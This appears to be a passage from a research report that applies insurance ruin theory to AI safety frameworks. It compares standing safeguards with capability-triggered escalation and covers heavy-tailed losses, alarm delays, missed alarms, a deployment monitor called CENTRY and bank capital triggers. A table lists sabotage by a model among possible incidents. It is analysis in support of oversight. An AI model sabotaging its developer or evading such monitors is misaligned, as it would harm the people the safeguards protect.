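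Even a small chance that the guarantor fails to pay can greatly increase the probability of ruin. Suppose that the guarantor in the 15-unit example fails to make one payment in 100, independently of everything else, and that each failure ruins the insurer. The ruin probability then rises from 0.23% to 3.2%. This is an overestimate, because an insurer that misses a top-up still has some surplus and may recover, but it shows how heavily the 0.23% figure depends on the guarantor paying. With capability-triggered escalation, the developer usually has to act as its own guarantor.

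The remaining assumption is the price of outside capital, which normally costs more than capital the insurer already has. *Dividend ratcheting and capital injection under the Cramér-Lundberg model* (2026) attributes this to transaction costs, underwriting fees and adverse selection (investors suspect that the companies asking for money are the weaker ones). The 1.6 multiple allows for some of this extra cost, but it makes the price depend only on the average payment.

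A guarantor would probably care about the spread of its payments as well as their average. Under the 15-unit contract, its payments average 3.1 with a standard deviation of 5.2, so it can easily pay out far more than it charged. If it charged expected cost plus one standard deviation, a floor of 3 would cost about 3 units, and an insurer with a budget of 15 could still reduce its ruin probability to about 4.4%.

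Catastrophe bonds give some idea of what investors charge in practice. Much like guarantors, their buyers earn a high return but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. At the end of 2025, the price was 2.13 times expected loss, at or below the bottom of the range for the past 25 years, according to Lane Financial analysts cited by the trade publication Artemis. Artemis also reports that the rating agency AM Best calculated an average of 2.97 for property catastrophe bonds in 2025. Cyber risk, which investors understand less well, costs more. The insurer Beazley paid 6.84 times expected loss on its 2026 cyber bonds and 10.71 times on its 2024 bonds, according to Artemis.

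We can put these multiples into Nie and colleagues' model and find the best contract at each price for an insurer with 15 units.

| Price relative to expected cost | Starting capital kept | Best floor | Ruin probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 15 | None | 6.84% |
| 1.6 | 10.05 | 7.23 | 0.23% |
| 2.13 | 10.2 | 5.7 | 0.8% |
| 2.97 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 2.4% |
| 6.84 | 13.4 | 1.9 | 6.3% |

At the prices investors charge for property catastrophes, the contract is still clearly worth buying, though the ruin probability is between three and ten times as high as at 1.6. At the 2026 cyber price, the gain is about half a percentage point, and at the 2024 cyber price it nearly disappears. Catastrophe bonds cover rarer and more extreme losses than the exponential ones in this model, so a guarantor of light-tailed losses might charge less. But a new risk with little loss history is more likely to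 be priced like cyber.

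## Repeating the calculation with heavy-tailed losses

With exponential losses, the floor was valuable because few losses were large enough to take an insurer from above the floor to below zero. Qazvini repeated the calculation for two heavy-tailed distributions, the Pareto and the lognormal (in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve). Neither has an exact formula for the ruin probability, so Qazvini rounded the losses to hundredths of the average loss, divided time into very short steps and calculated the probabilities recursively. In one case with exponential losses, this method gives a ruin probability of 2.19%, compared with the exact answer of 2.16%.

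### The same floor with three loss distributions

The average loss, arrival rate and premium loading are the same as in the earlier examples. Only the variance of the losses differs, at 1 for the exponential, 2 for the Pareto and 3 for the lognormal. Qazvini first finds how much starting capital gives a chosen ruin probability without a floor. The insurer then spends part of that capital on a floor of 3, at 1.6 times the expected cost of the payments, and keeps the rest.

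| Losses | Capital for 5% ruin | Ruin with a floor of 3, same budget | Capital for 1% ruin | Ruin with a floor of 3, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 16.88 | 2.19% | 26.54 | 0.41% |
| Pareto | 27.01 | 3.94% | 45.25 | 0.80% |
| Lognormal | 37.67 | 4.44% | 65.38 | 0.90% |

The floor removes more than half of the risk with exponential losses, about a fifth with Pareto losses and about a tenth with lognormal losses.

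The contract is still good value for money. At the 5% level, it costs the Pareto insurer only 0.25 units, because the guarantor rarely has to pay. Adding 0.25 units to the standing capital instead would lower the ruin probability from 5% to about 4.9%. But most of the risk remains after the insurer buys the floor, and a better contract doesn't change this much. With a budget of 15 units and exponential losses, the best contract cut the ruin probability from 6.84% to 0.23%. For Pareto losses and the same budget, Qazvini's best contract has a floor of 5.97 and cuts it from 15.8% to 10.6%. For lognormal losses, the best contract cuts it from 22.5% to 19.0%.

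If the guarantor charges three times the expected cost, the insurer has to choose the floor more carefully. With a budget of 20 units, the best contract lowers the ruin probability from 9.7% to 7.0% for Pareto losses and from 15.8% to 14.4% for lognormal losses, but some of the other contracts raise it.

Qazvini also asks how much capital an insurer could release for other uses if it bought the floor and kept its ruin probability unchanged. At a ruin probability of 5%, the Pareto insurer needs 24.18 units plus 0.32 for the contract, which releases 2.51 of its 27.01 units. For ruin probabilities from 1% to 5%, a floor of 3 releases 20 to 25% of the capital with exponential losses, 6 to 9% with Pareto losses and 3 to 5% with lognormal losses.

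Before subtracting the price of the contract, the floor is worth about 5.6 units of starting capital with exponential losses, 2.8 with Pareto losses and 2.1 with lognormal losses. These amounts hardly change between the 5% and 1% levels. A floor of 3 is therefore worth less than 3 extra units of standing capital for both heavy-tailed distributions. A guarantor that covers many insurers does not need to hold 3 units for each of them, but an organisation that acts as its own guarantor has to keep at least 3 units ready for a single full payment. With heavy-tailed losses, it would be safer if it added those 3 units to its buffer at the start.

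(This is not true of every floor. With a floor of about 6 and only 11 units of starting capital, we estimate from Qazvini's figures that the floor is worth about 8 units even with Pareto losses.)

The lognormal insurer needs the most capital and gains the least from the floor, even though the Pareto distribution has the heavier tail. The Pareto tail is heavier only for extreme losses. Losses between about 3 and 700 times the average are more likely under the lognormal distribution, and they cause most of the ruin at these levels of capital. The tail index alone is therefore a poor guide to how much capital an insurer needs.

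### Ruin from a single large loss

We can combine Qazvini's figures with the floor formula to estimate how often the first fall through the floor ruins the insurer. For the insurers in the table that start near the 5% level, the share is 5% with exponential losses, about a third with Pareto losses and about half with lognormal losses. The exponential share stays at 5% however much capital the insurer has, but at the 1% level the Pareto share rises to nearly 40% and the lognormal share to more than half.

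The share rises because, when a better-capitalised insurer fails, the cause is more likely to be one enormous loss. Korshunov (2016) proves a precise version of this "principle of a single big jump" in *On subexponential tails for the maxima of negatively driven compound renewal and Lévy processes*. When an insurer with very large starting capital is ruined, its surplus has almost always risen at roughly its normal rate until one loss exceeded everything it had. Just before that loss, the insurer would, if anything, have looked safer than when it opened.

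This also leads to a simple formula for the ruin probability. The surplus rises by θλm per unit of time on average, so a loss at time t has to exceed about u + θλmt to cause ruin. Losses of that size arrive at a rate of λ times the probability that a single loss is so large. Adding up these rates over all future times gives

ψ(u) ≈ H(u)/θ

where

H(u) = (1/m) ∫ᵤ^∞ P(X > x) dx

H(u), the integrated tail, is the share of expected losses that comes from the parts of losses above u. As u grows, the ratio of the formula's two sides approaches 1 for the Pareto, the lognormal and most other common heavy-tailed distributions. Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller (2004) show in *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Lévy Insurance Risk Processes* that the formula also holds if the surplus has additional, normally distributed random fluctuations.

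For Qazvini's Pareto losses, H(u) is (3/(3 + u))³. The losses have a tail index of 4, but the ruin probability falls only as the inverse cube of capital, because an insurer that operates indefinitely has unlimited time to suffer a very large loss.

To find the probability of ruin within a limited period, we stop adding at the end of that period, and Korshunov proves that this also gives the right answer. If the period is short enough that the surplus barely grows relative to u, the ruin probability is close to λtP(X > u), the expected number of losses larger than the starting capital. Doubling the capital then divides the probability by 16 instead of 8. So a standing buffer is somewhat more effective when it only has to last a limited time, but the risk begins on the first day, and an escalation planned for later doesn't reduce the risk that comes before it.

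Ruin can also come much later with heavy tails. Qazvini models insurers with a starting capital of 10 and a floor of 3. Among those that eventually fail, one in twenty lasts beyond time 168 with exponential losses, 211 with Pareto losses and 254 with lognormal losses.

### The shortfall grows with the capital

With exponential losses, the average shortfall at ruin is one average loss, whatever the starting capital. With heavy tails, a larger buffer means that ruin is rarer but worse when it happens. Klüppelberg and colleagues prove that, for large u, the chance that the shortfall exceeds y, given that ruin happens, is close to

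H(u + y)/H(u)

For the Pareto losses, this is ((3 + u)/(3 + u + y))³. The median shortfall is about a quarter of the starting capital, and the average is about half. An insurer that starts with 1,000 units and is eventually ruined is typically about 260 units short. With a tail index of 2, the median shortfall would be about as large as the starting capital, and the average would be infinite.

A guarantor who promised to cover shortfalls up to some fixed amount would therefore cover a smaller and smaller share of them as the insurer grew. We can use this to find out what happens to the value of the floor. Rearranging the floor formula gives

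ψₖ(u) = [ψ(u − k) − G(u − k, k)] + G(u − k, k)ψₖ(k)

The term in square brackets is the probability that the insurer's first fall below the floor ruins it. By the result on shortfalls, this is close to ψ(u − k) × H(u)/H(u − k). Since ψ(u − k) is close to H(u − k)/θ, the term is close to H(u)/θ, and so to the ruin probability without a floor. The other term is the probability that the guarantor rescues the insurer and it fails later. If k is fixed, this becomes negligible as u grows, because almost every fall is too large for a rescue. The ratio ψₖ(u)/ψ(u) therefore tends to 1, which means the floor's proportional effect on the ruin probability disappears as u grows.

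Raising the floor in step with the capital doesn't help. If losses are Pareto and k is always half of u, many falls through the floor are now small enough for a rescue, but a rescued insurer restarts with a large surplus and is very unlikely to fail afterwards. The second term is again negligible, and the ratio still tends to 1. This is because the height of a floor below the starting capital doesn't affect how large a single loss has to be to cause ruin. An insurer with a surplus of 1,000 is ruined by a loss of 1,100 whether its floor is 3 or 500.

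For fixed floors, we can also calculate the limit in units of capital. The floor of 3 is worth 2.8 units in Qazvini's Pareto examples, and its value falls slowly towards 2.3 as the starting capital grows. No floor can be worth more than about 7.5 units in this limit, because a floor helps only insurers that survive the large loss but would have failed later with their remaining capital. That ceiling depends on the variance of the losses and disappears if the variance is infinite, although the ratio still tends to 1.

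A given percentage increase in a large starting capital reduces the ruin probability by about the same proportion, whatever the starting amount. With a tail index of a, multiplying the capital by (1 + δ) multiplies the ruin probability by about (1 + δ) to the power −(a − 1). For an index of 4, 10% more capital cuts the ruin probability by about 25%, whether the insurer starts with 1,000 units or 10,000. If an insurer already has 1,000 units, using another 500 as a floor would lower its ruin probability by about 2%, while adding them to the starting capital would lower it by about 70%.

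### How far the limit applies

These limits describe insurers with far more capital than the ones in Qazvini's tables. For the Pareto insurer with 27.01 units, the large-loss formula gives a ruin probability of 0.5% instead of the true 5%. With 45.25 units, it gives 0.12% instead of 1%. We estimate that the formula's result is still about 10% too low at 450 units, where the ruin probability is less than two in a million.

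The usual alternative is an approximation for small premium loadings, which treats ruin as the result of many ordinary losses. It gives 2.7% and 0.24% for the same two insurers, which are also too low. In *Uniform Approximations for the M/G/1 Queue with Subexponential Processing Times*, Olvera-Cravioto and Glynn (2010) study the equivalent problem of long waits in a queue and find a middle region where neither approximation works if the tail is heavy enough. *Heavy traffic and heavy tails for the maximum of a random walk* (2014) describes an approximation for Pareto-like tails that sums three terms, one for accumulated ordinary losses, one for a single large loss and one for combinations of the two.

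Ruin in Qazvini's examples probably often follows a run of moderately bad luck, which reduces the surplus until a loss that the insurer could have absorbed earlier ruins it. A top-up can interrupt such a sequence, which explains why the floor still removes a fifth of the risk for the Pareto insurer. But that fraction does not apply to much smaller ruin probabilities. If the target is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, a floor of 3 removes almost none of the risk with Pareto losses, while it still removes about 61% with exponential losses.

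### The cost of standing capital

Heavy-tailed losses also require larger standing buffers. Reducing the ruin probability from 5% to 1% takes about 10 extra units of starting capital with exponential losses, 18 with Pareto losses and 28 with lognormal losses.

The difference grows at lower ruin probabilities. With exponential losses, the insurer needs another 9.7 units of capital for each fivefold reduction in ruin probability. With Pareto losses, once the capital is large, it must instead multiply its capital each time by a fixed factor that depends on the tail index.

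| Tail index | Effect of doubling capital on ruin probability | Capital multiple for a fivefold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Divided by 8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | Divided by 4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | Halved | 5 |
| 1.5 | Reduced by 29% | 25 |

At a tail index of 1.5, an insurer would need roughly 25 times as much capital to cut its probability of ruin from 5% to 1%. Few organisations could afford that, so the advantage of a standing buffer over a floor would be of little practical use. Most would have to either accept the higher risk or find a way to make losses smaller or rarer.

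For a tail index of 4, the comparison is closer. An insurer that can buy a small floor cheaply should usually do so, because the contract removes some risk, but it should not reduce its standing capital by much in return. In the Pareto example with a floor of 3, it can safely release at most about a tenth of that capital.

### Losses with an infinite mean

If the tail index is 1 or below, expected losses exceed any premium, and *Computation of ruin probabilities for general discrete-time Markov models* (2013) confirms that ruin is then certain for every starting capital. A floor doesn't prevent this, because the surplus keeps falling back to the floor and each fall has some chance of causing ruin.

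There is an exception in theory. Klüppelberg and colleagues allow income to arrive in sudden windfalls as well as at a constant rate. If the windfalls have a sufficiently heavier tail than the losses, the surplus can drift upward even though the mean loss is infinite. It is hard to think of a safety programme whose gains would be that much heavier-tailed than its losses.

More capital can still delay ruin. In Das and Kratz's Pareto example, doubling the buffer from 50 to 100 lengthens the average wait for a single loss large enough to exhaust it from about 2.1 to 4.0 units of time, though smaller losses combined will usually exhaust it sooner. Anyone relying on such a buffer needs to know what will have changed by the time it runs out.

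### Putting a cap on losses

Limiting the size of each loss changes the calculation more than raising the floor does. Suppose the Pareto insurer pays a reinsurer to cover the part of any loss above 10, again at 1.6 times the expected cost. These parts make up only 1.2% of expected losses, but the insurer's own losses now have a maximum, so they are light-tailed and Lundberg's bound applies. We calculate an adjustment coefficient of 0.12 after the insurer has paid for the cover. The ruin probability is then at most 3.9% with 27.01 units of capital, down from 5%, and at most 0.44% with 45.25 units, down from 1%.

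The cap works because one loss can no longer ruin a well-capitalised insurer. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Lévy Processes and Random Walks* (2016) gives the probability of ruin when the cap is a fixed fraction of the starting capital and the period grows in proportion to that capital. If the cap is 40% of the capital, ruin takes at least three large losses. With a tail index of 4, the ruin probability then falls as the ninth power of capital, compared with the third power without a cap, so doubling both the capital and the cap divides it by about 512 instead of 8. *Sample-path large deviations for Lévy processes and random walks with Weibull increments* (2017) calls this "the principle of the minimal number of big jumps". Chong and Borovkov (2025) find the same pattern for the total of many capped losses in *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables*.

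When ruin takes several losses, a trigger also has time to act. After the first large loss, the insurer is weakened but solvent, and a top-up can restore its surplus before the next. If the cap is no higher than the floor k, and the guarantor always pays at once, ruin is impossible, because the surplus is at least k whenever a loss arrives and no loss exceeds k. A cap and a trigger therefore work well together, but the cap is a form of standing protection and has to be in place before the first large loss.

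A reinsurance contract that covers only a fixed number of the largest losses is weaker than a cap on every loss. Albrecher, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Finite-time ruin probabilities under large-claim reinsurance treaties for heavy-tailed claim sizes*, show that the ruin probability under such a contract still falls only as a power of capital if the losses have a Pareto-like tail. A cap on each loss also fails if many losses happen together and their total has no limit. In insurance, the reinsurer pays the part of a loss above the cap, but the damage still occurs. For an AI developer, only a limit on the harm itself would count, such as a restriction on how many systems a model can affect before someone can intervene.

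For losses with an infinite mean, the cap may have to be very low. In Das and Kratz's example, the premium covers expected losses only if no loss can exceed about 5.7, roughly five times the median. With a cap of 50, equal to the starting capital, expected losses would be more than twice the premium, and ruin would still be certain.

The insurer must also keep its premium loading as its surplus grows. *Probabilistic Approach to Risk Processes with Level-Dependent Premium Rate* (Denisov, Gotthardt and colleagues, 2023) analyses an insurer that lowers its premium towards the break-even rate as its surplus grows. Its ruin probability falls more slowly than any exponential as starting capital increases, even if losses are bounded. For example, suppose that exponential losses of mean 1 arrive on average once per unit of time, and that the premium exceeds break-even by 5/z when the surplus is z.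 The ruin probability then falls only as the inverse fourth power of starting capital. A developer that relaxed its precautions after each quiet year could create the same problem, even if it had limited the damage from any single incident.

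## Allowing for late, missed and false alarms

The floor calculations assumed instant top-ups, but no AI developer could respond that quickly. Two actuarial models show how much of a trigger's value remains when top-ups are delayed. One allows top-ups only at inspections, and the other adds a delay before the money arrives.

### Inspections and slow payments

The inspection model comes from Zhang and colleagues. In one of their examples, losses and inspections each occur once per unit of time on average. Losses have a mean of 1, and the premium is 50% above expected losses. The insurer starts with 10 units and has a floor of 8. The table gives the ruin probability for exponential losses, which have a variance of 1, and for another light-tailed distribution with a variance of 2. We calculated the columns for no top-ups and immediate top-ups from the standard formulas.

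| Variance of losses | No top-ups | Random inspections | Nearly regular inspections | Immediate top-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.41% | 0.25% | 0.034% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

With exponential losses, the inspected floor still removes more than 80% of the risk, but ruin is 7 to 12 times as likely as with immediate top-ups. With the more variable losses, waiting for inspections only about doubles the probability of ruin, but it adds 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for exponential losses.

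Regular inspections do better here because a random schedule sometimes leaves a long gap. But an insurer that starts with no capital does better with random inspections, because it needs help almost at once and a random inspection may come early. Its ruin probability is 34% with random inspections and 41% with nearly regular ones.

Raising the floor can't make up for infrequent inspections. Zhang and colleagues point out that with a very high floor, the insurer is almost completely safe after its first top-up, so nearly all the remaining risk comes before the first inspection. For exponential losses and random inspections, we calculate that an insurer starting with 5 units has a 1.2% chance of ruin before the first inspection, and no floor can reduce its ruin probability below that. Inspecting four times as often lowers this limit to 0.24%.

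They also ask how often owners who pay for both the top-ups and the damage from ruin should inspect. The best frequency rises abruptly with the cost of ruin. For an insurer with a starting capital of 4, a floor of 5 and a 20% loading, the owners should never inspect if ruin costs them as much as 10 average losses. They should inspect about 2.6 times per unit of time if it costs 20, and watch continuously if it costs 30. Inspections are free in this model, so a real schedule would be less frequent. But where ruin means an irreversible disaster, the harm is far greater than 30 ordinary losses, which strengthens the argument for continuous monitoring.

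Money can also arrive late after everyone has seen the problem. Ramsden and Papaioannou (2019), in *On the time to ruin for a dependent delayed capital injection risk*, give administration and fundraising as the usual reasons. In their model, the insurer can continue temporarily with a negative surplus. It covers a shortfall of up to k immediately from available funds. A larger shortfall requires outside money, which arrives after a delay, and the insurer is ruined if another loss of any size occurs first.

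They derive an exact formula for exponential losses and exponentially distributed delays. With a mean loss of 1 and a mean delay of D, the ruin probability is

ψ*(u) = K exp(−Ru)

where R is the adjustment coefficient and

K = λD(1 + cD) / {(1 + λD)[cD + (1 + cD)θ exp(k)]}

The factor λD/(1 + λD) is the chance that another loss arrives before the money does. We can apply the formula to the earlier insurer with 15 units of capital and a 20% loading, assuming that the insurer can cover shortfalls of up to 3 immediately and that losses arrive once per unit of time on average.

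| Mean delay for larger shortfalls | Chance that another loss comes first | Ruin probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.18% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.39% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.90% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.36% |
| Money never arrives | 100% | 1.64% |

A delay equal to the average time between losses therefore removes a little more than half the value of the outside money, while a delay a tenth as long removes about 11%. So whether three months is a long delay depends on how often losses occur.

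The model is strict in counting even a trivial loss during the delay as ruin. However, the table may understate the risk of ruin, because it uses the same average delay for every large shortfall, whereas a company usually needs longer to raise a larger sum. Ramsden and Papaioannou extend their model to allow for this. An AI developer would probably face the same problem, since a serious safeguard failure would take longer to repair than a minor one.

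### Alarms that sound before a loss

In both models, the insurer asks for money only after a loss, whereas a capability threshold should start the escalation before one. To compare that escalation with a standing buffer, we only need to know how strong the safeguards are when an incident happens, so we don't have to track a surplus.

Suppose that safeguards can contain any incident up to a certain severity. That level is m before the escalation and M after it. Once the danger is real, incidents arrive at an average rate of λ per year, and p(x) is the chance that an incident's severity exceeds x. The exposure window, L, is the time between the danger becoming real and the stronger safeguards being in force. Over a period of T years from the start of the danger, the expected number of incidents that overwhelm the safeguards is

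λ[L p(m) + (T − L) p(M)]

A developer with a margin of M from the start would expect λT p(M) incidents too severe for its safeguards. Delay therefore adds λL[p(m) − p(M)], which is the number of incidents expected during the delay multiplied by the chance that an incident is too severe for the weaker safeguards but not for the stronger ones.

The window has three parts:

L = detection lag + build time − lead time

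The window L is the detection lag plus the build time, minus the lead time, or zero if the result is negative. The lead time runs from when the model reaches the level that should set off the alarm to when the danger becomes real. The detection lag is how long the developer takes to discover that the model has reached that level, and the build time is how long it then takes to put the stronger safeguards in place. For example, if the lead time is six months, detection takes two months and building takes seven, the window is three months.

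Let λ be 0.1 a year, T five years, L a quarter of a year, m 5 and M 10. Incidents then occur about once every ten years on average, so there is a 39% chance of at least one in the five-year period. For a heavy tail, let p(x) = 1/x for severities of 1 or more. For a light tail, let p(x) = exp(−x).

| Expected overwhelming incidents in five years | Heavy tail, 1/x | Light tail, exp(−x) |
|---|---|---|
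| Margin of 5 throughout | 0.100 | 0.0034 |
| Trigger from 5 to 10, three-month window | 0.0525 | 0.00019 |
| Standing margin of 10 | 0.050 | 0.000023 |

The trigger is 5% worse than the standing margin when the tail is heavy and more than eight times as bad when it is light. In absolute terms, however, the delay matters more with the heavy tail, where it adds 0.0025 expected incidents, about 15 times the 0.00017 it adds with the light tail.

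The ratio is small with the heavy tail because the larger margin achieves less. Doubling the margin from 5 to 10 halves the chance that an incident overwhelms the safeguards, so three months without the larger margin make little difference over five years. With the light tail, the same increase divides that chance by 148, so almost 90% of the expected overwhelming incidents happen in the 5% of the period when the weaker safeguards are in force.

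The trigger is as safe as a standing margin of 7.9 with the light tail and 9.5 with the heavy tail. It would stay within 10% of the standing margin of 10 with a window of up to six months for the heavy tail, but only about 30 hours for the light one. A developer with light-tailed risks may not care, because the risk would still be tiny after an eightfold increase.

Delay can, however, add more expected overwhelming incidents under a light tail than under a heavy one. The two distributions in this example differ at a severity of 5, which 20% of incidents exceed under the heavy tail and 0.7% under the light one. If we stretch the light-tailed exponential distribution so that 20% of incidents exceed 5 under both, then 4% exceed 10 under the exponential. The trigger now gives 0.024 expected overwhelming incidents and the standing margin 0.020, so delay adds 0.004, which is more than in the heavy-tailed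 case. The number added depends mainly on how often incidents exceed the weaker margin. That frequency matters a great deal for the choice of m, and a developer can't estimate it from the tail index alone.

Several details of the window can change the result:

- **Uncertain timing.** Average delays can hide exposure. If detection and building together take either 6 or 12 months, with equal probability, a lead time of 9 months covers the average. But half the time there is still a three-month window, so the expected window is six weeks. An early finish in one case doesn't compensate for a late one in another.
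- **Repeated thresholds.** If models reach a new danger level every year, and each one opens a three-month window, the developer is exposed for a quarter of the time. With the same margins each time, the trigger is then 25% worse than the standing margin with the heavy tail, and about 38 times as bad with the light tail.
- **Concentrated incidents.** The formula uses the same λ before and after the escalation. If attackers rush to exploit a new ability before safeguards improve, the rate during the window could be several times higher, and the cost of delay rises in proportion.

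A pause can shorten the window. If the developer stops all use of the model when the alarm sounds, and secures it against theft, people are not exposed while the safeguards are being built. The build time then drops out of the formula, and the window in the earlier example falls from three months to zero. The if-then commitments require something like this when safeguards are not ready. But a pause can't recall weights that the developer has already published or that someone has already stolen. The formula also can't show whether AI developers can achieve a small L, which requires evidence about their delays so far.

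### Missed and false alarms

So far the alarm always sounds eventually. Let q be the chance that it doesn't sound at all during the period, so that the weaker safeguards stay in place throughout. The expected share of time spent under them is then

s = q + (1 − q)L/T

and the expected number of overwhelming incidents is λT[s p(m) + (1 − s)p(M)].

With a 10% chance of a missed alarm and the same three-month window, s rises from 5% to 14.5%. The expected number of overwhelming incidents rises from 0.0525 to 0.057 with the heavy tail, and from 0.00019 to 0.00051 with the light tail. In the light-tailed case, the expected number with the trigger is about 22 times the number with a standing margin of 10.

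Over five years, a 10% chance of a miss does as much harm as a guaranteed six-month delay, and over ten years, as much as a guaranteed one-year delay. A developer that has cut its response time to a few weeks may therefore gain more from better tests than from responding even faster.

Repeated testing turns some misses into delays. If a developer tests twice a year and each test has an independent 80% chance of detecting the danger, the average detection lag is about four and a half months. Three of those months come from waiting for the next test, and the rest from tests that miss the danger. But misses are often not independent. A test that covers the wrong tasks will miss the danger however often the developer runs it.

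False alarms reduce the savings that made the trigger attractive, because the developer strengthens its safeguards when there is no danger, but they don't add overwhelming incidents. Suppose the dangerous ability has a 20% chance of appearing within the period, and the alarm sounds in 90% of the cases where it appears and 30% of the cases where it doesn't. The developer then escalates in 42% of cases, and more than half of those escalations are unnecessary. With a perfect alarm, it would escalate in only 20%.

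Making the alarm more sensitive usually means fewer misses and a longer lead time, but more false alarms. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. Suppose an overwhelming incident would cost 1,000 times as much as five years of escalation. If the danger is real, raising the margin from 5 to 10 for the whole period prevents 0.05 expected incidents with the heavy tail and 0.0033 with the light one. With the heavy tail, escalation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 2%, so the policy would break even with 98 false alarms out of every 100. With the light tail, the chance must be above 30%.

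Such a policy may be hard to sustain. After many expensive false alarms, managers will be tempted to ignore the next one or raise the threshold. Either response increases q, which the calculation assumes is constant.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, analyse these errors for a system that monitors an AI model after deployment. It observes the model's behaviour and continually updates risk ratings for the data, the hardware and the model itself. When a rating exceeds its threshold, the system restricts that component. The operator can control only the ratings, whereas people are harmed by the true risk. Banerjee and Raju therefore prove a bound that connects the two:

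P(true risk is too high) ≤ P(true risk is too high but the rating is acceptable) + P(the rating is too high)

The first term on the right is the probability of undetected danger, which they call a dangerous false negative. The second is the rating overshoot, the chance that the rating exceeds its threshold despite the operator's controls. Suppose the operator wants at most a 5% chance of excessive risk. If undetected danger has a probability of 3%, the operator must keep the overshoot to at most 2%. If undetected danger has a probability of 6%, the bound can't guarantee the 5% target, however tightly the operator controls the ratings.

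The requirement becomes stricter as the number of components and periods grows. To guarantee a total probability of at most 5% for three components over 12 months, split equally across components and months, each component would need a monthly limit of about 0.14%. The bound is also cautious because it counts every overshoot, including false alarms, as excessive risk.

Banerjee and Raju also bound the false-alarm rate when conditions are normal. If the estimate fluctuates around its average in a bell curve, a threshold two standard deviations above the average gives a false alarm in at most about one check in 15. At three standard deviations, the limit is about one in 180. But raising the threshold weakens their guarantee on detection time, because a real increase in risk then exceeds the threshold by less.

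CENTRY bounds the time needed to contain a danger by the sum of a detection time and a regulation time, which is much like L without the lead time. However, the detection result makes the very favourable assumption that the monitor has the new level towards which the risk is moving and uses it from the moment the change begins. A developer facing a new kind of danger would not have this information. The developer would also have to estimate the probability of undetected danger from data, which is hard to obtain because the relevant cases are the ones that the monitor missed. CENTRY is therefore more useful as a list of what a developer has to measure than as evidence that its alarms will work.

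### Did bank capital triggers fire in time?

Banking has a long record of triggers that regulators had a legal duty to act on. Since 1991, US law has required them to take "prompt corrective action" when a bank's capital falls below set levels, in order to limit losses to the federal fund that insures deposits by dealing with weak banks early.

*Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports that more than 300 insured institutions had failed since the financial crisis began in 2007. The estimated cost to the insurance fund was almost $60 billion. *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*, an article in the trade newspaper *American Banker*, summarises the agency's findings. The triggers relied on capital, which deteriorates later than other signs of a bank's health, and they did little to save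 troubled banks or contain the cost.

A review published that September by the central bank's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had implemented prompt corrective action appropriately. It attributed the limited effect to the reliance on capital and to the suddenness and severity of the economic decline. Slow regulators were therefore not the main explanation, at least for this part of the system. The alarms generally sounded when the rules required, but the rules were based on the wrong measure for an early warning. A bank's reported capital falls when it recognises losses on its loans, which can be long after it made the bad loans. The lead time in the exposure window was therefore too short and possibly negative, and a faster response to the same alarm could have recovered only part of the lost time.

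Two decades earlier, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) had recommended a different kind of trigger, a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action in response to specific unsafe practices. The report examined 72 cases and concluded that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of them. Regulators had concentrated on capital instead of the practices that were depleting it. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, but regulators did not choose those cases at random, so the action may not explain all of the difference. Unsafe practices come before the losses, so a trigger based on them should give a longer lead time. An AI developer has a comparable choice between waiting for incidents and testing for the abilities that could cause them.

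Some banks may have survived because they raised capital early to avoid the restrictions, so the number of failures doesn't show that the capital triggers were useless. But the triggers did not protect banks whose losses came too quickly as well as a larger standing buffer would have.

Contingent capital is closer to a promised top-up. A bank issues bonds whose investors lose their money if a trigger is met, which strengthens the bank's equity without raising new funds in a crisis. Credit Suisse had about 16 billion Swiss francs of these bonds, with numerical triggers set at common equity of 7% of risk-weighted assets or lower. The ratio was 14.1% at the end of 2022, and the numerical triggers were never met.

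Customers were withdrawing their money on a huge scale all the same. On 19 March 2023, the day UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse with government support, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered the bank to write the bonds down to zero. FINMA relied on another clause in the contracts, which covered extraordinary government support. The write-down came as part of the rescue, too late to prevent the need for one. Even a few months earlier, it would probably have helped only a little, because cancelling bonds increases a bank's equity but doesn't provide cash to repay depositors.

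This was more a missed alarm than a late one, because the trigger measured capital and the immediate danger was a loss of confidence. The authorities could act only because the contracts also contained a broader clause. Even so, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2025 that the write-down lacked a sufficient legal basis, and FINMA said it would appeal. A broad clause can catch dangers that a numerical threshold misses, but someone has to decide to use it, and that decision may come late or be challenged.

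## Translating a frontier AI safety framework into the model

Bank capital triggers did badly mainly because they measured the wrong thing. Whether AI developers have done better depends on what they measure, how early they act and what they have promised to do. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

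Developers revise these frameworks often. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as its newest. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Matching the terms

| Ruin theory | Closest counterpart for an AI developer | Quality of the match |
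|---|---|---|
| Surplus | The harm that safeguards and society could still absorb | Poor: nobody keeps a running balance |
| Losses | Incidents such as misuse, theft of model weights or sabotage by a model | Good, though severity has no single unit |
| Premium income | Continuing work that restores protection, such as fixing newly found weaknesses | Poor: it has no steady rate |
| Standing buffer | Safeguards that apply whatever the capability tests show | Fair |
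| Alarm | A capability threshold, or a warning level short of it | Good |
| Top-up | Stronger safeguards, a delay or a pause | Fair: it prevents later losses but doesn't repair earlier ones |
| Ruin | A catastrophe that no one can reverse | Good |

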